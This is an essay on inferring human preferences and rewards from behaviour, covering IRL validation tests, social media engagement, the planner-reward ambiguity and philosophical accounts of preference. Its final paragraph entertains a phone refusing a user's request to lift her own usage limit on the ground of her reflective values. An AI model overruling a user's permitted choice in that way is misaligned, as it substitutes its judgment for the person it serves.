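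A later Brookings brief on the experiment (2026) puts unwanted use at about a third of participants' social media use. It also mentions a March 2026 decision, in a case brought against Meta, that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The experiment doesn't show how much of the unwanted use was due to the apps' design, because it varied people's limits and payments, not the apps.

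### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement data can point out that answering a survey commits users to nothing. A user can ask for more serious journalism and never read it, whereas watching videos for an hour takes an hour of their time. Surveys are also hard to run on the scale that a feed needs. For example, *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research platform that kept its weekly surveys to one question per topic and still got very few responses.

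Noise alone can't explain the Twitter result, however. If tired participants had answered at random, the two feeds would have received similar ratings, even if participants actually preferred one of them.

Self-flattery is a more serious worry because it could bias answers in one direction. People may reject angry political tweets to avoid seeming like someone who enjoys them. Participants who only wanted to look respectable would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too, but these attacks stayed about as common when the researchers ranked tweets by stated preference. The answers therefore seem at least partly candid, though they may still have been flattering in other ways.

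Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this bias by asking young adults to design a feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. Participants chose more reliable sources and were more satisfied with the result than with a feed designed for engagement. The bias may remain, though, since people can be as high-minded on behalf of others as they are about themselves. The study had only 20 participants and deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so its results can show how people explain the gap but not how common it is.

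The phone experiment is the best response to the objection that what users say they want is just talk, because it compares one kind of behaviour with another. People restricted their own future use, and on average they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits, which is only about 55 cents for each hour of use the limits prevented. So they did want to use their phones less, but not strongly. Their phone use also doesn't prove that they valued every minute, since many gave up nearly an hour a day for $2.50 an hour.

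### When behaviour and stated preferences diverge

Some kinds of engagement seem to be much better evidence of what users want than others. Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 with their answers to a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and pleasure. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

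Stanford HAI's article also says that people engage more with content they disagree with. Epstein's account, in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), is narrower. He located the conflict in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a large influence on the algorithm. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow did reflect their values. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, similarly said that the system for predicting replies had been the largest source of posts that provoke anger. According to Bier, giving it 15 times more weight for friends' posts cut such content by an order of magnitude.

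A reply is usually more ambiguous than a like. Someone may reply because they enjoy arguing, because they feel a duty to correct a falsehood, or because they are too angry to scroll past. An algorithm that counts every reply as a sign of interest can't distinguish these motives, and neither can a questionnaire about values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which some users wanted to see misinformation so that they could talk to family and friends about it. Such users might welcome a post that contradicts their values.

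Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people choose which values to promote in their own X feeds. In the 188 feeds they analysed, the average rank correlation between the new order and the original was 0.06, so a post that came above another in the original feed had only about a 53% chance of doing so in the new one. Participants could often tell which feed reflected their chosen values, but this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Recognising a feed doesn't mean preferring it, though, and almost any ranking that ignored engagement might have differed from the original by as much.

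Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. This suggests that extra use can have little value to users, but the increase in engagement was so small that wellbeing might not have changed noticeably even if people had valued the extra use.

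More recent trials suggest that platforms don't always have to choose between engagement and other goals. In a two-month experiment described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users and toxic posts was just as enjoyable. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that polarization fell without a loss of engagement in a six-month trial of five alternative rankings with 9,386 people. But researchers chose the goal of reducing polarization, so the result doesn't show that users wanted a less polarizing feed.

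The evidence that behaviour diverges from what users say they want is strongest for political posts, angry replies and use that people try to limit in advance. For tweets in general, engagement and stated preference agreed slightly. Choosing whom to follow seems to reflect people's values better than replying does, but the feed influences that choice too. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. A chronological feed built from those choices would still carry the algorithm's influence.

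## What each test rules out, and what survives them all

Clicks, ratings and phone limits led to different conclusions about what social media users want. The eight tests differ in a similar way, because each changes something different and holds the rest fixed. The table shows what a clear pass on each test would count against, though several of the cases fell short of a clear pass.

| Test and case | What it varied | What a pass counts against | What survives a pass | What a failure means |
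|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction (taxi and car routes) | The trips | A reward that fits only quirks of the fitted trips | Equivalent rewards, habits, map errors recorded as preferences | The reward and choice model predict badly even on unchanged roads |
| Simulation (motorway lane changes) | Whether each decision starts from the human's position or the model's | Models whose small errors build up | Equivalent rewards, or a wrong planning horizon offset by a wrong reward | Some part of the model is wrong, but not necessarily the reward |
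| Parameter recovery (tracking a blob) | The true reward of simulated people | Faulty code, too little data, weights the task can't separate | Any way in which real people differ from simulated ones | The estimates would be unreliable even if the model were right |
| Agreement (drivers, Twitter users, a dam operator) | The person, session or period | Chance variation in the estimates | Errors that recur every time, shared habits | The method is unstable, or people's aims, beliefs or skills differ |
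| Expert inspection (intensive care, cost maps) | Who judges the reward | Visible faults, such as a wrong sign | Plausible but wrong rewards | The reward has a fault, or the expert is mistaken |
| Transfer (school subsidies) | The payments people faced | Habits that ignore money, wrong exchange rates between money and schooling | Rewards that differ only in ways the payments don't affect, mistaken beliefs about schooling | The model misjudges how people respond to the change |
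| Endorsement (being driven in one's own style) | Whether the person drives or rides | Rewards that produce rides the person dislikes | Rewards that please almost anybody, flattering ones | The reward is wrong, passengers want something different, or people misjudge their own driving |
| Stated preferences (social media feeds) | The kind of evidence | The idea that people mostly engage with things they don't want | Errors that affect both behaviour and answers | Behaviour, answers or both are misleading |

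Tests that use behaviour in a single environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because those rewards give the data the same distribution (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

### Passes that share an assumption

Passing a test is evidence for a reward only if a wrong reward would have been likely to fail. Rewards A and B from the two-street example do equally well on prediction, simulation and agreement, so passing all three tests doesn't change the odds between them. Observing the driver on a single morning after the roadworks would change the odds. If the driver turned right, the odds would shift towards A by a factor of 2.7, because Reward A gives that turn a probability of 73% and Reward B gives it 27%.

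Tests can also partly overlap. Suppose the right reward passes every test and a wrong one has a 50% chance of passing a prediction test. One pass doubles the odds that the reward is right. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would double them again, to four times the original. But if 90% of the wrong rewards that pass the prediction test also pass a simulation test, the second pass multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, bringing them to about 2.2 times the original.

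Prediction, simulation and agreement tests usually overlap heavily, because researchers run them with the same features and choice model, and often the same records. Tran and colleagues warn that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs or constraints that the model leaves out.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example from simulated driving. A driver concentrating on traffic cones may fail to notice a patch of ice between them and drive over it. An IRL model that assumes full attention could explain this with a bonus for driving on ice, and a further bonus if the ice lies between cones. Because the driver's attention would work the same way next month, the bonus could predict new drives, reproduce them in simulation and look stable over time. The method could also pass a recovery test by correctly inferring the bonus from simulated drivers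 who did like ice. A sign warning of ice would be a better test, since it should change the behaviour of a driver who hadn't noticed the ice but not of one who enjoyed it.

Transfer tests change the environment but keep most of the model's other assumptions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that their earlier result about slightly wrong discount factors applies to any choice model that potential shaping leaves unaffected, so a more realistic model of human error would probably have the same weakness. They also note that people seem to discount hyperbolically (steeply over the near future and more gently later on), whereas the standard models use a constant rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that earlier methods treat a person's policy as fixed over time, even when they allow for human error.

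Endorsement and stated-preference tests depend less on the choice model, but both rely on what people say, which may differ from what they want or do. Someone who wants to seem considerate may approve of a cautious car and ask for a civil feed, and a clinician may describe the guidelines instead of actual practice.

Passing two tests is most persuasive when no single error could easily explain both results. The separate perceptual test in the blob study and the limits people set on their phones were useful for this reason. A reward that predicted people's response to a new incentive and also matched limits they set for themselves would have better support than one that passed several tests on the same log of clicks.

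### Maximising, minimising and reflex

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour, in every possible situation, would leave a more basic ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if

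p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy. The researcher observes only π and has to work out both p and R.

A driver always reaches the quiet street, turning left before the roadworks and turning right after them. At least three pairs fit this behaviour perfectly. The last column shows what a self-driving car would do if it adopted each pair's reward and pursued it without error.

| Reward | Planner | Driver's turn before roadworks | Driver's turn after roadworks | Street the car would choose |
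|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for quiet, 1 for busy | Choose the highest reward | Left | Right | Quiet |
| −2 for quiet, −1 for busy | Choose the lowest reward | Left | Right | Busy |
| 0 for everything | Turn left before the roadworks and right after, whatever the reward | Left | Right | Either |

The driver in the second row hates quiet streets and always does the worst possible thing. The driver in the third row wants nothing and acts by reflex. Both descriptions make exactly the same predictions as the one in the first row, even though they sound absurd. Any reward fits the observed behaviour if the planner ignores rewards and produces that behaviour regardless.

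This matters when a machine is supposed to do better than the person it learns from. A car that copied the driver would take the quiet street whichever row was correct. A car that replaced the driver's planner with a perfect one would have to know the reward. If it couldn't tell the first row from the second, either street might be the wrong one, and taking the wrong one would lose 1 unit per trip. Choosing by coin toss would lose 0.5 on average in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

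### Why changing the environment is not enough

The usual ambiguity between equivalent rewards shrinks when researchers observe behaviour in several suitable environments. The ambiguity between maximising R and minimising −R does not. The softmax rule shows why. Reversing the sign of the reward and of the noise scale σ also reverses the sign of Q, and

exp(−Q/−σ) = exp(Q/σ)

so every choice probability stays the same. This is true for any street map, toll or subsidy. A negative noise scale describes someone who tends to choose worse actions over better ones. Researchers exclude that possibility by requiring σ to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption about people but not something they could learn from the choices. The proofs that two environments can determine a reward depend on the same assumption, because they treat the noise scale as known.

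Reflexes are easier to test. A driver with the reflex "always turn left" would turn into the busy street after the roadworks, so a transfer test can rule that reflex out, but not one that someone constructs afterwards to match the results. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows what the person would do in every circumstance, so such a reflex always exists and no further observation could contradict it.

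A change in the environment may also change the person. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch may override the agent's preference for the first button, free it to press the second button it preferred all along, or change which button it enjoys. The same problem arises when someone behaves differently after months with a new social media feed, and a correct forecast of the new behaviour would not show which explanation is right.

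### Why simplicity may not pick the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists generally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reflex in the table is among the simplest, even though it has to list the driver's response to every situation.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that generates something. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits generates the person's behaviour, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The reflex pair, whose planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward and whose reward is zero, adds only a few instructions to that shortest program, so it is close to the minimum length.

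The same trick works with a planner that seeks immediate reward and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else. This closely resembles the "trivial estimator", which turned a driver's habits into a reward. The minimising pair is nearly as short as the maximising one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the reflex, which runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces.

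These results show that some bad explanations are very simple. Simplicity would favour them only if the sensible explanation is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. They point out that a sensible planner must specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and the sensible pair would have to include information about these judgements that the behaviour alone does not supply.

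The conjecture is open to doubt. A sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people do work by planning towards goals, the shortest program might contain those goals and that planning. The reflex pair would then have to include them too, plus its extra instructions. Under the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann treat pairs as similar in complexity if they differ by no more than some small constant, so two pairs could count as similar despite a difference of this size.

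The minimising pair is harder to dismiss in this way. Reversing both signs turns the first pair into the second, and vice versa. The programming language determines which pair is slightly shorter, and it has nothing to do with the driver.

### Assumptions about human psychology

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building them into the inference, rather than concluding that people's rewards are unknowable.

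One obvious assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. In a discussion of Armstrong's argument, one commenter pointed out that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against the reversed reward. Armstrong replied that this rules out some bad rewards but leaves a vast number of others, so researchers would need to add much more information. That is a fair warning about inferring everything a person values, but it is less worrying for a study with three weights and a narrow task, where a few assumptions may exclude most of the alternatives.

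More detailed assumptions can make a large difference. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inferences about a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors gave a high probability that the person did not care about the task. When the person finally did it, the model treated the whole sequence as noisy, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. In a model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the probability that the person didn't care never became high, because procrastination could explain the delay.

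*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied such assumptions more systematically by simulating people with different biases and trying to infer which of 64 rewards each one had. Treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than making no inference. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than assuming noise. With a correct model, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones did. For example, a far-sighted driver might merge the same way regardless of whether they cared about speed, while a short-sighted driver would try to pass only if they cared about speed.

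These findings support using better models of human psychology, but they come from simulations where the researchers knew the rewards. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not do the same with real people because they would first need to know each person's true reward, and any method of finding it would depend on assumptions about that person's psychology.

A less demanding approach assumes only a limit on how badly people do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward under which each person's loss stays below a declared limit. Suppose a driver takes the quiet street on 73% of mornings. If quiet is worth 1 more than busy, the driver loses an average of 0.27 per trip, and if it is worth 1 less, the driver loses 0.73. A limit of 0.3 keeps the first reward and excludes the second. More people can narrow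 the set further, but only if the limits are right. A limit of 0.2 would exclude the first reward even if it were true, and more data could not bring it back. Nobody can lose anything under a reward that is the same everywhere, so it always survives this test, and the researchers need further conditions to remove it.

### Evidence from outside the choices

Researchers can also look at how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls an opponent's bet. Two opposite rewards could explain her call. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better.

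Her reasoning would show which is correct. She either estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. This only works if an observer can tell which part of the process represents the chance of winning. Labels make that easy in a computer program written for the example, but a human brain has none.

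Asking her would be much easier. A strict defender of the reflex explanation could object that speaking is also behaviour, so a person with no reward could say "I wanted the money" by reflex. Using her answer as evidence therefore requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is plausible, and the Twitter audit relied on it, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

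Such evidence is most useful when it could have contradicted the inferred reward. If the poker player had written down beforehand that she hoped to lose, and had turned down a chance to win more money in private, the explanation based on money would be doubtful. It would still be true that no evidence can logically prove what she wants, but that would be no reason to take the reflex explanation seriously.

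### How accurate is accurate enough?

A more practical reply is that an inferred reward doesn't have to be perfect. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes between imitating people, which at best matches their performance, and learning what they care about so that a machine can do better. Imitation doesn't require finding the right planner and reward, because every pair that fits a person's behaviour reproduces it. Even a machine that does more than imitate may need to know only a small part of what a person wants, such as how large a gap they like between cars on the motorway.

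Hong and colleagues' upper bound on the error in an inferred reward supports this reply, but the bound holds only under certain conditions. One condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate should not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

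Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee may be too loose to help. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the difference D between the assumed and actual behaviour is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The formula gives 3.6 for two actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89. D is 0.11 between a driver who turns left on 73% of mornings and a model that predicts an even split. The formula therefore allows for errors far too large to accept, although the real errors may be small, as they were in the maze simulations.

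Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that some new environments would magnify a small error in the reward, so they do not guarantee how well a machine would perform in an unknown one. They agree with Skalse and Abate on this point. The case for accepting limited accuracy is strongest when researchers can say where they will use the reward and how much error they can tolerate there.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate reward either. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong would score 98%, so a prediction test would rank the wrong reward higher. The error would matter to anyone using that reward to plan the person's next hundred days.

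### Preference as a pattern of choice

How worrying this is depends on what a preference is. In the revealed preference tradition, which the economist Paul Samuelson founded, preferences summarise consistent choices. Saying that someone prefers quiet streets means that they choose them when they can. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a modern version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economic models are about choices and that evidence about brain processes can't refute them.

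On this account, two rewards that imply the same choices in every possible situation express the same preference, so maximising R and minimising −R differ only in notation. A reward that predicted everything a person would choose would be a complete success, and the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would be harmless.

Held-out trips on the same roads cover a tiny part of a person's possible choices, so transfer tests matter most. The limits people set on their phone use are also evidence, because setting a limit is a choice about which options to have tomorrow. Gul and Pesendorfer's work on temptation represents self-control in this way, as a preference between sets of options. Survey answers carry less weight because they commit people to nothing.

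Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to achieve a goal doesn't mean wanting to fail. A defender of revealed preference can reply that the theory doesn't claim to describe wanting in that sense. This reply works for forecasting, but it makes conclusions about welfare harder to justify. Rawat and Rust say one advantage of structural models is that they can assess whether a change in public policy makes people better off. Such an assessment must also assume that people are better off when they get what they would choose.

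### Preference as a state of mind

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman reject the idea that preferences are only patterns of choice. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman treats a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives after taking into account everything that matters to them. Preferences cause choices, but only together with beliefs. Hausman's example is Romeo, who kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet, since he doesn't know she is alive.

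Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about IRL with the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes the person knew it was closed, it will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

Beliefs and preferences can also offset each other exactly. Suppose one driver is certain that the left-hand street will be quiet, and values quiet at 1 unit of reward. Another thinks there is only a 50% chance of quiet, but values it at 2. Both expect to gain 1 unit by turning left, so both turn left 73% of the time. If they learn that the street is always quiet, the first driver's behaviour stays the same, but the second will turn left 88% of the time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies more generally what an agent might do in new conditions when its behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about the world.

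Sen also objected that the same act can mean different things in different settings. Someone may politely leave the last apple in a bowl but take an apple if there are two. These choices are inconsistent under a model whose only feature is getting an apple. A defender of revealed preference can describe the option the person declined more precisely, as "taking the last apple". But Sen would say that choosing this description over countless others requires knowing something about the person's reasons.

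On this account, behavioural tests provide important but incomplete evidence. For example, a perfect forecast of the dam operator's releases would not separate the operator's priorities from their beliefs, but an interview might. Endorsement tests are useful because people know something about their own preferences, but that knowledge can be very limited, as it was for the students who failed to recognise their own driving. On this account, a person minimising −R and a person maximising R would also have different states of mind, so at most one of those descriptions could be true of the driver.

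### Values as what a person would endorse on reflection

Other philosophers hold that people's preferences may differ from their values, even if researchers could read those preferences perfectly. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone depends on what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. In John Rawls's related idea of "reflective equilibrium", people reflect by adjusting their principles and judgements until they fit together.

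On this account, a reward could pass every test of prediction and still miss what the person values. Someone might know exactly how an evening on social media will go, want to keep scrolling, and wish they didn't want to. Endorsement and stated-preference tests come closer to what the person values, but a rating given just after a ride involves little reflection. The phone limits are better evidence because people chose them in advance, with help in thinking about their ideal use. But a person might still change the limits after learning more about how the apps affected them.

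Nobody can observe fully informed reflection, and its result may depend on how it happens. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which researchers asked people about a well-known puzzle in choosing between gambles, then argued for one of the answers. When some participants changed their minds, defenders of this account could say they had reflected and improved their view, while a critic could say the researchers had simply persuaded them and that an argument for the other side might have worked just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann consider proposals such as reflective equilibrium too loosely defined to supply a reward.

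### Where the accounts disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the purpose is clear. People with any of these views can agree that the motorway model failed, that a navigation company can rely on drivers' habits, and that new evidence about beliefs improves forecasts, because information changes behaviour.

They disagree once the behavioural facts are settled. Suppose researchers can predict perfectly that a woman will set a 30-minute limit on an app in the morning, try to get round it in the evening, and say the next day that she wishes she had stopped. A defender of revealed preference sees these as choices from different sets of options at different times. On this view, a good model has to predict all of them, but no further fact makes the morning choice more genuinely hers than the evening one.

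On Hausman's account, researchers would also need to know whether her ranking changed during the day or she acted against a ranking that stayed the same. Her behaviour that evening could be identical in both cases, so they would need evidence about what she was thinking. On the reflective account, even a change in her ranking might not settle what she values, because she might reject the evening's preference if she thought about it clearly.

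The answer affects what a phone should do when she asks it to remove the limit at 10 p.m. If her current choice decides the matter, the phone should remove it. If the phone should serve what she would endorse on reflection, it may have a reason to refuse, unless on reflection she would also object to the phone overruling her. Predicting what she will do next can't settle this, because everyone in the dispute already agrees on the prediction.
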